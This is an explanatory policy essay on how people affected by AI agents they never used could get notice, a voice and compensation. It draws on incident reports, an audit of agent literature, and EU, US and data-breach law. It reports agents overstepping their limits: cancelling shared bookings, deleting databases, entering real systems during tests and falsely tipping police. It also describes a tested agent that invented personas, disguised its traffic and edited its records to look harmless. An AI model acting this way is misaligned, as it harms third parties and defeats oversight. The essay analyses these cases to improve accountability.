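# Notice, consultation and compensation for people affected by AI agents they do not use

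## Who is affected by an AI agent they never used, and what do voice and recourse mean?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools or websites with little step-by-step human approval. It can send an email rather than only draft one, as a chatbot would, and it can also book travel, fill in forms, edit shared files and change customer records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to be able, among other things, to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer rather than merely converse. Bookings, inboxes and records often concern several people, so an agent that works for one of them can affect the others, who may never have chosen to use an agent. Several bodies of law, most of them older than AI, bear on what those people can find out,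 whom they can complain to and who pays for their losses.

In an invented case, Ana and Ben are flying to a friend's wedding on a single booking, which Ana made. Her plans change, and she tells the AI agent on a travel company's website to get her money back. The agent cancels the whole booking. Ben finds out at the airport, buys another seat at the last-minute price and arrives after the ceremony.

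This case involves four parties. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the model or the agent, and Ben may never have heard of it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent into operation, here the travel company, which may also be the developer. Ana is the *user*, the person who gives the agent its task. Ben is the *affected person*, meaning a person or organisation that an agent's action affects but that did not build, deploy or instruct the agent.

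The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described a case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the alleged developers, the man who deployed the agent and the gym member who lost the place as separate parties (*Incident 1642*). The man who deployed the agent was also its user, as is anyone who sets up an agent for private errands.

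Researchers use related terms that do not quite match these. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI subject", but includes a user, a student whom a chatbot told to die. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines a "non-owner" as anyone who interacts with an agent without administrative control over it, which leaves out Ben because he did not interact with any agent.

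### What can happen to a non-user

Bodily injury is the most serious effect, though the example again has to be hypothetical. An agent updating a caterer's menu might drop an allergy warning, and a guest could end up in hospital. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public registers. They note that these mainly involve software, and that physical harm from comparably autonomous robots is still to come.

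Damage to property or data has already happened. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and every backup. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also disrupted the platform's customers.

People can lose money without any damage to their property. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. A shop that relied on such a service would lose a day's sales even though its stock and files were intact.

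Wang and colleagues also describe cases involving loss of reputation and privacy. After a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code, the agent published a post that accused him by name of discriminatory gatekeeping. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration, and no one had to approve the export first.

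Wasted time sounds trivial until it adds up. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, cite magazines whose editors faced so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online portals. (A person with a chatbot can do this too; an agent makes it easier.)

The last kind of harm is a small loss spread over many people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent, which can overwhelm another company's service. If ten thousand of that company's customers each lose five minutes, the total is more than 800 hours, but no customer has lost enough to complain. Allmendinger and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that such widely spread harms go unrecorded. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed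 with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to shared goods such as the information ecosystem. Their explanation is that when a harm falls on everyone, no single person can hold the company to account. This is plausible, though companies write these filings for investors and have little reason to list harms to other people.

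### The person who gives permission and the person who needs a remedy

Studies disagree on how much of the harm from AI falls on people who weren't using it. Li and colleagues coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people who had not directly or intentionally interacted with the system. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the person using it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. However, a large share of their sample is malicious use, much of it deepfakes, and incident registers based on news reports favour sensational cases, so their result is not a reliable guide to how often agents doing ordinary tasks harm non-users.

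The argument about agents doesn't depend on such a rate, because it rests on how delegation works. Ana could give permission to cancel, but Ben needed his seat back. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that these two roles often fall to different people once an agent acts on shared records, accounts or bookings. Wang and colleagues reached much the same view from their incidents and add a third role, the person who has to repair the damage, who is often neither the person who delegates nor the person harmed. They present this as a pattern in the cases and give no percentage.

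If an agent affects someone other than its user, safeguards built around the user don't protect that person. A "Cancel this booking?" prompt lets Ana decide but gives Ben no say. The user's incentives also change. People who choose a technology ordinarily take on some of its risks along with its benefits, which gives them a reason to be careful. Li and colleagues point out that this check fails when users get the benefits and other people bear the harm.

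Users may want to help the people their agents affect. Ana likes Ben and would probably ring the travel company on his behalf. But many affected people are strangers to the user, and goodwill does not help when nobody can undo the action. In the gym case, the agent could not restore the lost place even on request.

### Why a non-user is worse placed than a user

Ana has an account, so she can log in, read what the agent reported, change its settings and write to customer support. Ben has no account and can do none of these things. Wang and colleagues observe that companies handle disclosure, consent and repair at the agent's interface, and that the people harmed by the more autonomous agents in their collection often had no interface to the agent.

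Ben also has no contract with the agent's developer or deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI, points out that where no contract covers harm to third parties, a stranger has to look to the common law, the rules that courts have built up case by case, and may find no help there.

Chocron and colleagues describe the evidence of an agent's actions as split between two parties. The affected party sees the messages, the traffic or the missing booking. The company that hosts the AI model has logs that tie each model call to a customer account, but it cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. Neither party alone can link the action to the account. Investigators do combine the two kinds of evidence by hand in individual cases, but a traveller with a cancelled seat will not get such an investigation, and Chocron and colleagues think the method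 will not keep up as agents multiply.

Often the affected person does not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that, by default, most of the 30 agents in their index do not tell users or third parties that they are AI. If Ben asks the airline what happened, it may truthfully tell him that the travel company cancelled the booking. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, trace part of this problem to computer science, whose standard picture of an agent includes only the agent and the person who programs or instructs it. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, does provide for third parties. They need to know that the agent is acting for someone else so that they can decide whether to deal with that person. This would be of limited help to Ben, since he never had a deal to decide on.

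*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, found that no instrument it examined that was in effect gave the claimant it considered an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have an error corrected. General rights that do not mention AI may still apply.

Non-users have one advantage over users, who commonly accept terms of service that can limit what the company owes them. Ben accepted no terms for the agent, so a limit in Ana's agreement does not bind him merely because she accepted it. He may well have accepted the airline's own conditions of carriage, however. It is uncertain how far this advantage extends. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, has left open how contracts that divide risk in advance interact with the ordinary rules of liability when several AI agents are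 involved.

### Voice and recourse

A person affected by an agent might reasonably want both voice and recourse. *Voice* is a chance to be heard on whether and how an agent is used, before or during its use. *Recourse* is a way to have an agent's action reviewed or corrected, or to be compensated for it. For Ben, voice might mean that someone had consulted travellers when the company decided whether its agent could cancel a shared booking on one person's word. Recourse would mean getting his seat back or being reimbursed for the new one.

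People can have voice without recourse, or recourse without voice. A company might consult widely and then ignore every complaint, or pay promptly for harm that a brief consultation would have prevented. Money also repairs some losses better than others. A traveller who misses a wedding, for example, can recover the fare but not the chance to attend.

An affected person may go through four steps: being told, being heard, complaining and being paid. Being told, or *notice*, means learning that an agent acted, who is responsible and what one can do about it. The other steps depend on notice, because people cannot comment on a plan they have not heard of and will struggle to complain about an agent whose operator they cannot name. Being heard mostly happens before the agent acts, while complaining and being paid mostly happen afterwards. Many cases should end at the complaint. For example, if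 the travel company restores the seat the same afternoon, Ben has little left to claim.

### How much of this is visible in public

Shi and DiFranzo looked for these steps in what researchers and companies publish about agents. Their audit, dated August 2026, covers 63 public items released since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. An item qualified if it described a system that could do more than answer with text, described some of what connects the model to the outside world, and gave enough detail to code at least two functions. One main coder marked each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable.

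Recovery counted as "present" only if there was a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair an outside effect, so an agent that only retried a failed task did not qualify. A feedback form counted as a way to challenge an action only if the item also documented a route to review.

The audit is based on what Shi and DiFranzo call an action path, which follows one consequential act through seven stages to check whether they connect. The table applies the path to Ana and Ben, and its last column gives the number of items in which the function closest to each stage was clearly present. For the first two stages, those functions are limits on the agent's authority and access to tools.

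| Stage | Question | Ana and Ben's booking | Clearly present, of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what? | Ana can give up her own seat, but perhaps not Ben's | 17 |
| Action | Which change mattered? | The cancellation of the whole booking | 40 |
| Trace | What evidence links the request to the effect? | Ana's instruction and the command sent to the booking system | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still stop it? | A pause before cancelling that shows both names | 6 |
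| Validation | Who checks, and on what independent evidence? | A separate look at the passenger list | 4 |
| Recovery | What can anyone repair? | Ben's seat, or the cost of a new one | 2 |
| Contestation | How can an affected person obtain a review? | A complaint route that works without Ana's login | 1 |

The stages are not strictly chronological, since a checkpoint is useful only before the action takes effect, but they need to work together. Even a perfect record of the cancellation won't help Ben if complaint handlers cannot find it, and a rule protecting fellow travellers has no effect if the agent's permissions don't reflect it.

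Of the 63 items, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties, but the items seldom described what those people could do in response. Only one item gave a clear route to challenge an action. It was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, and it did not describe a working agent.

Contestation was clearly present in only 1 of the 63 items, but it was partly visible in 28, unclear in 31 and absent in 3. Recovery was partly visible in 38. Shi and DiFranzo chose the items for their technical detail, so the counts cannot be generalized to all agents. They report no independent second coder, and the counts depend heavily on where one reader drew the line between "partial" and "present". The contrast between actions and remedies did appear in both the research papers and the other sources, and a cruder word search found a similar pattern.

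The audit's largest limit is that it covers only public material. A paper on how well an agent navigates websites need not describe a complaints desk, and a travel company may run a good one that no paper mentions. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that an outsider who reads what is published about agents will learn a good deal about what they can do and very little about how to get a mistake corrected. Shi and DiFranzo point out that even where a complaints desk exists, an affected person who has had no notice and has no reference number for the action cannot find the process for challenging it.

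## How would affected people learn that an agent had acted on them?

On 7 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the Philadelphia police that 81 days earlier one of its models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model had filled in a public web form late on 18 July, claiming to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

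The false homicide tip did little damage, because it went to spam and investigators never saw it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department knew nothing of the matter until Anthropic got in touch, and then found the submission in its own tip records. It had been there for almost three months. According to KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, the police had no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems but still called the delay "unacceptable".

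Most of that delay came before Anthropic itself knew about the submission. It found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Legal deadlines for notice usually start when an organisation discovers a problem, so even a very strict one would have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Shortening it further depended on someone checking what the agent did.

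### Who noticed, and who told whom

Three other incidents came to light that summer. The table gives the dates from the side of those affected.

| Affected party | Date of the act (2026) | Who detected it | Date of notice | What the responsible organisation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | An account of the incident and a meeting |
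| Three organisations whose systems Claude models entered | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July; one could not be reached at first | Joint work on repairs |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | On or before 16 July | Hugging Face | 21 July, when OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own | A public report and an outside investigation |
| An open-source software project and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code | 25–28 July | A maintainer, who refused the code; the tester, on 28 July | Around 4 August; exact date not public | Removal of what the agent had left behind |

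The three organisations in the second row were the worst placed to find out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had asked Claude models to break into fictional targets, but a misconfiguration gave the models a live internet connection and they entered real systems instead. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one case, a model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

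Anthropic searched for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one two days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three cases within a day and sent out notices three days after that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, dating from January, which the company found in August among transcripts that the first scan had overlooked. By September it had notified everyone affected, but the fourth organisation had waited at least half a year, and it learned of the intrusion because of a chain of events that began with a break-in at a different company.

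Hugging Face detected an intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had hacked part of its systems, according to an analysis by the law firm DWT. Hugging Face did not say whose agents they were. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, disclosed this five days later.

In the software project, a human maintainer refused a malicious code change without being notified that an AI agent was behind it. The agent was taking part in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent invented several people to press the maintainer for approval. The maintainer could judge the code, but had no obvious way to discover that these people were all one AI agent being tested by the British government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) dates the publication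 of AISI's findings to 4 August. AISI told GitHub before then, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted.

Notice can also come late or go to the wrong place. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when a newspaper asked.

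In nearly all these cases the notice went to an organisation, and any other people affected depend on that organisation to tell them. The Philadelphia police have not said which murder the tip concerned, so the victim's relatives cannot learn from the public record that a machine invented a witness in their case. Anthropic notified the company that ran the database, and if any of the several hundred rows described private individuals, it was up to that company to tell them.

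All four incidents in the table happened during tests, so the timelines are probably better than they would be in ordinary use. AI developers keep full transcripts of their tests and have reasons to reread them. A small travel company may keep few logs from its booking agent and look at them only after a complaint.

### Being told that the other party is an AI

The simplest form of notice is telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI, unless the circumstances make it obvious. People must be told no later than the first interaction.

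This rule helps someone who gets a call or a chat message from an agent. It doesn't help Ben, the traveller with the cancelled seat, because the agent dealt with a booking system and never with him. The Philadelphia form falls somewhere in between, because a police officer might eventually have read the tip, but the model interacted only with a web page.

Article 26 of the same Act covers people who never used the system. Organisations must tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. The high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring, but not cancelling a plane ticket.

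A person who knows that an AI agent was involved may still not be able to find out who operated it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is Scott Shambaugh's account of how an agent publicly accused him, a volunteer, of gatekeeping in February 2026. Shambaugh knew what had happened, when, and that an AI agent had done it, so a label reading "this is an AI" would have told him nothing new. But he could not tell whose computer the agent was running on, and he had to ask publicly for its operator to get in touch. The operator later did so anonymously, which gave Shambaugh an explanation of sorts but no name to put on a complaint.

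### Identifiers for agents and for single actions

To address this second problem, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier, just as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. Anyone who dealt with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They consider identifiers most worthwhile where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting real people.

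In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues add a way to tie an agent's identity to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. They also discuss channels for reporting incidents and ways to reverse an agent's actions. An identifier would be far more useful to Ben if it led to someone who could give him back his seat.

Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so the sender has to prove that it is genuine. Digital signatures do this in a few steps:

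1. The deployer creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. For each request the agent sends to a website, the deployer's software uses the secret key to compute a signature and attaches it.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if the sender did not hold the secret key, or if someone altered the signed part of the request on the way.

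OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests like this.

If the travel company's agent signed its requests, the airline would have good evidence of who sent the cancellation. Ben would have that evidence only if the airline stored the signature and gave him the details when he asked. The signature would also identify only the sender, while Ben needs to identify one cancellation among the thousands a busy agent might make in a day.

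An *action identifier* would let him do so. It is a reference that links one agent action to its record and to the organisation answerable for it, much as a tracking number links a parcel to its delivery record and courier. Ben's notice might read: "An AI agent operated by this travel company cancelled your seat at 14:02 on Tuesday. To dispute this, quote the reference below." With this shared reference, the travel company could find Ana's instruction, the airline could find the command it received, and a complaints clerk could match the two without a forensic investigation.

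The Philadelphia case shows that even a crude version works. Once the police knew the date, the time and the name of the website, they found the tip in their records and confirmed that nobody had acted on it.

The organisation that receives the agent's request is often better placed to send the notice than the deployer. The travel company's agent may have a record only of the booking it cancelled, whereas the airline has a passenger list with Ben's name on it. The airline may still lack his address, because Ana made the booking and gave only her own. A rule about notice would therefore have to settle who sends it and where the contact details come from.

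### What the Senate bill would add

A bill before the US Senate would create part of this system. Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to DWT, the bill would let consumers appoint an AI agent to shop, post and manage accounts for them, and would require the platforms it covers to admit those agents on the same terms as the user.

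In return, the companies providing the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They would have to keep auditable records in real time, protect the user's data, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, would identify or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions.

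This could help an affected person indirectly. If an agent registered under the scheme misused a platform, the platform could trace it to a provider, which would have a record of what the agent did. But the bill's protections are for the person who appoints the agent. The components that DWT lists include no duty to tell anyone else that an agent has acted on them. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, and it does not deal with agents that work through the user's own browser, where the agent looks like the user to the platform.

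DWT's analysis, from late August or later, describes the bill as pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner's package also includes the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

### Reports that stop at an authority

Legislators have so far done more to require reports to governments than notices to affected people. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident to a national supervisory authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread violations or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

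California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours instead of 15 days.

None of these duties requires anyone to notify the affected person. An authority may decide to warn people, and its enquiries may produce facts that they can use later. But if Anthropic had reported the false tip to an authority on the day it discovered it, and had done nothing else, the police could still have been unaware that the tip was false.

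Many incidents would not produce a report. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether this definition required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI did report it, and the AI Office judged the report insufficient. A cancelled seat or a false tip that went to spam is much further from the threshold.

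US federal policy has moved in the same direction. On 9 October, after Anthropic published its account of the false tip and other incidents, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. The task force, named after the administration's term for AI, warned that "delayed notification", inadequate corrective action and failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

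The warning responded to a complaint that an affected party had heard the news late, but the system that followed is designed to inform the government. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of a channel for AI companies to alert officials to breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could create such a duty.

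On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on agents in training and evaluation. They ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what their agents did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central concept, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. That makes sense for a regulator trying to learn how safeguards fail. For example, Anthropic's 20 unintended visa applications on a State Department website are informative even though the department processed none of them. But it also means that the category was not designed with affected people in mind. The logs could still help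 them, since a company that can reconstruct an agent's actions for NIST can also work out whom it should notify.

### Data-breach notices as a model

Data-breach law already requires organisations to tell strangers about an event that was invisible to them. When a company loses personal data, the people it describes often do not know that the company held it. California passed the first US state law on data-breach notices in 2002, and every other state has followed. The EU has had a general duty to notify since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018.

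Each of these laws has to specify what triggers notice. US state laws typically list types of information, such as a name together with a social security number. The GDPR's trigger is based on risk. The organisation must tell the regulator about a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must also tell the people themselves if the risk to them is likely to be high.

The deadlines differ too. Under the GDPR, an organisation should notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, and the people affected without undue delay. Since January 2026, California's limit has been 30 calendar days from discovery. In July, Anthropic notified the three organisations about 72 hours after identifying the incidents. It took nine days to notify the Philadelphia police, which would meet California's limit but not the GDPR's 72-hour limit.

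California requires data breach notices to follow a format that an ordinary person can understand. Separate headings cover what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing, what the recipient can do and where to find out more. These headings would also work well for notices about an AI agent's actions if the second covered the action taken instead of the information involved.

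*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is the best-known attempt to test whether the notices help. US states adopted their laws in different years, so the paper compares changes in identity theft between states that already had a law and states that did not, using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

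This effect is real but modest, and it has two explanations. People who get a notice can protect themselves, for instance by watching their accounts, and companies that expect to send embarrassing letters may take better care of their data. The study measures the combined result. The data are also imperfect because many victims of identity theft never report it, and a law that makes people more aware of the problem could increase reports while reducing thefts.

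*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), a later study of US breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017, again found that notification laws reduced the rate of identity theft only slightly. It also found that when state attorneys general posted the notices online, the wider security community could learn from them.

Surveys help explain why the effect is small. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) found that 44% of Americans who recalled a recent notice had already heard about the breach from another source. But 62% of those notified accepted free credit monitoring, so people do respond when the notice comes with something easy to accept. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people breaches that had exposed their own email addresses. The participants had been unaware of 74% of these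 breaches.

Some agent incidents already fall under these laws. The usual duties could apply to the financial firm whose agent exported customer records, just as they could if a person had exported them. Ben's cancellation almost certainly isn't a data breach, because an authorised agent changed the record in the normal way.

Applying the model to Ben would require a different trigger. Breach laws require notice based on the category of data or the level of risk. A rule for agents could require it when an agent changes somebody else's booking, money, records or reputation. The threshold of harm would probably need to be low, at least where a public body is involved, since the Philadelphia police had good reason to want to know about a tip that had caused almost no harm.

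The deadline would have to change even more. Someone whose data leaked on Monday can often still protect themselves on Thursday, because thieves may take time to use what they stole. If Ben's flight leaves on Tuesday, a 72-hour deadline is nearly useless to him, while an automatic message in the first minute could save his trip. The deadline should depend on how long the action can be reversed. That favours automatic notices sent at the time of the action, with slower notices, sent after an investigation, as a backup for acts that the deployer did not intend and discovers only later.

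### Too many notices, too much exposure, and agents that hide

The most obvious objection to such notices is that people already ignore data breach letters, and agents may soon take far more actions than companies have breaches. If every rescheduled meeting produced a formal notice, Ben could miss the one that mattered to him among hundreds of others.

A rule can avoid much of this by requiring different kinds of notice for different actions. If an agent cancels someone's seat, that person should get a message immediately. If it moves a meeting by half an hour, the updated calendar entry is enough, provided it shows that an agent made the change. Other actions could go into a record that people can check if they suspect something. This is workable, but someone must decide in advance which actions are serious, and an agent's designers may not realize that a half-hour delay could make someone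 miss a train.

Users' privacy is a more difficult problem. Suppose Ana is leaving a violent partner and uses an agent to withdraw from their joint booking. A prompt, detailed notice would tell the partner what she has done and perhaps when. If the affected person is a stranger, the notice can give the deployer's name and a reference number instead of the user's name, and the deployer can withhold the user's identity unless a court or complaints body requires it. But on a booking for two people, the partner will guess who withdrew. Notice rules would need exceptions for cases of danger, and some affected people would learn less as a result.

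Affected organisations may also want privacy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says it notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House. Private notice to the affected party can be combined with a public report that omits names, but people who rely on one of the unnamed organisations will not learn from the report that it was affected.

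Hoefer also worries that companies may write less in incident reports, because a frank account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew could help someone suing it. This is a stronger argument against publishing complete technical investigations than against notifying the people affected. Ben needs to know that his seat has gone, who cancelled it and how to get it back, not why the model misread the booking. A company can give that notice before it understands the cause, as OpenAI accepted in its apology to Australia.

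Some agents, and some people using agents, try to avoid being found, and no signature scheme can make a fraudster sign. AISI had not told the agent in its test to deceive anyone, but the agent created false identities, edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and used a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

Defenders of identifiers can reply that much of the harm comes from mistakes by agents whose operators are not hiding. The travel company has no wish to conceal its agent, and Anthropic came forward voluntarily. Websites could also refuse to let unsigned software take serious steps, such as cancelling a ticket, which would give honest deployers a reason to sign. But human visitors don't sign their requests either, so an agent that passes for a person gets through. If a site responds by demanding proof from everybody, it makes life harder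 for people who have never used an agent. Against deliberate concealment, affected people have to rely on other defences, such as the software project's maintainer, who distrusted the code, or AISI's security team, which noticed unusual traffic leaving AISI's own systems.

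## What does environmental law require before a project affects people?

A notice sent after an AI agent has acted can help someone seek a remedy, but it comes too late for them to object. People who live near a planned road or mine can often object before the project is approved, through an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a legally required study of the project's likely effects that is usually open to public comment. The practice began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Most countries now have some form of EIA.

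NEPA binds the federal government, so it covers a private project only when the project needs federal money or permission. Suppose a company wants to dig an open-pit copper mine on federal land in the American West. Rosa keeps cattle three miles downstream and draws her water from a well. She has no contract with the company and will gain nothing from the mine. The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management must approve the mine before it can open, so NEPA applies.

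### The mine from proposal to decision

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House advisory body, issued regulations in 1978 that set most of the procedure for almost half a century. CEQ has withdrawn them, but they remain the fullest version of the American model.

Under those regulations, the bureau would first decide how much study the project needs, a step called *screening*. A "categorical exclusion" covers a class of actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment. If an action isn't excluded and the bureau expects no significant effects, or cannot tell, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, as it would for a large open-pit mine, it must write a full environmental impact statement. An agency needs neither document when it has no discretion over the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's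 *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*.

*Scoping* settles what the statement will cover. The bureau publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and asks for comments. Because few ranchers read it, the 1978 regulations also required "diligent efforts" to involve the public, which could mean an announcement in a local newspaper or a letter to nearby landowners. Rosa might write back that her well already runs low every August, which the company's engineers could easily miss.

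The bureau then drafts the statement, which has to describe the project's foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm, any irreversible use of resources, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including not building the mine. Under the 1978 regulations, the bureau had to publish the draft and allow at least 45 days for comment. Rosa could then check the bureau's predictions. If it predicted that the water table would fall by two feet, she could ask a hydrologist whether that was right.

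The bureau then had to respond to substantive comments in the final statement by changing an alternative, adding a new one, improving its analysis, correcting a fact, or explaining why the comment called for none of these. It could answer similar letters together, and it did not have to agree with any of them.

The bureau announced its decision in a separate public document. It had to identify the alternative that was best for the environment, even if it had chosen another, and state whether it had adopted every practicable way of reducing the harm. The permit also depended on other laws, so a finished statement did not entitle the company to its mine.

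Monitoring was the weakest stage. The bureau had to carry out the protective measures it had promised and, where applicable, run a programme to monitor them. But it had no general duty to check whether its forecasts were right, so if Rosa's well dried up faster than predicted, she might be the only person to notice.

### What a court can do

Rosa would have to sue over a poor statement under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, because NEPA does not itself give her a right to sue. She would also need *standing*, the legal right to bring a particular matter before a court. In a US federal court, she would have to show that the approval causes her a concrete injury, such as a threat to her well, and that a ruling could remedy it. A general dislike of mining would not be enough. She would also be wise to comment first, because in *Department of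 Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) the Supreme Court held that challengers had forfeited objections they had not raised with the agency.

The judge would then ask whether the bureau had acted arbitrarily or capriciously. According to Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, the test is whether the agency properly considered the issues it had to address, not whether the court agrees with its decision. In NEPA cases, courts have long described this as requiring the agency to take a "hard look" at the environmental consequences.

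Under *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), an agency that takes a hard look at a project's harms can still approve it. The US Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. A lower court faulted the agency's impact statement, partly because it lacked a complete plan for reducing the harm. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that NEPA requires a procedure, not a particular result, and "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". After following the procedure, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

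By the same reasoning, the bureau could find that the mine will dry up Rosa's well, publish that finding and still approve the mine. She would have no grounds to object under NEPA, though she might under water law or the terms of the permit.

Some lawyers think calling the Act purely procedural is misleading. Biber (2026), in *NEPA is an environmental protection law*, argues that procedure shapes outcomes, in environmental law as elsewhere. This is compatible with *Robertson*, since a duty to publish an embarrassing forecast may change a decision that no judge could overturn, though how often that happens is an empirical question rather than a legal one.

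### How the United States has narrowed the procedure

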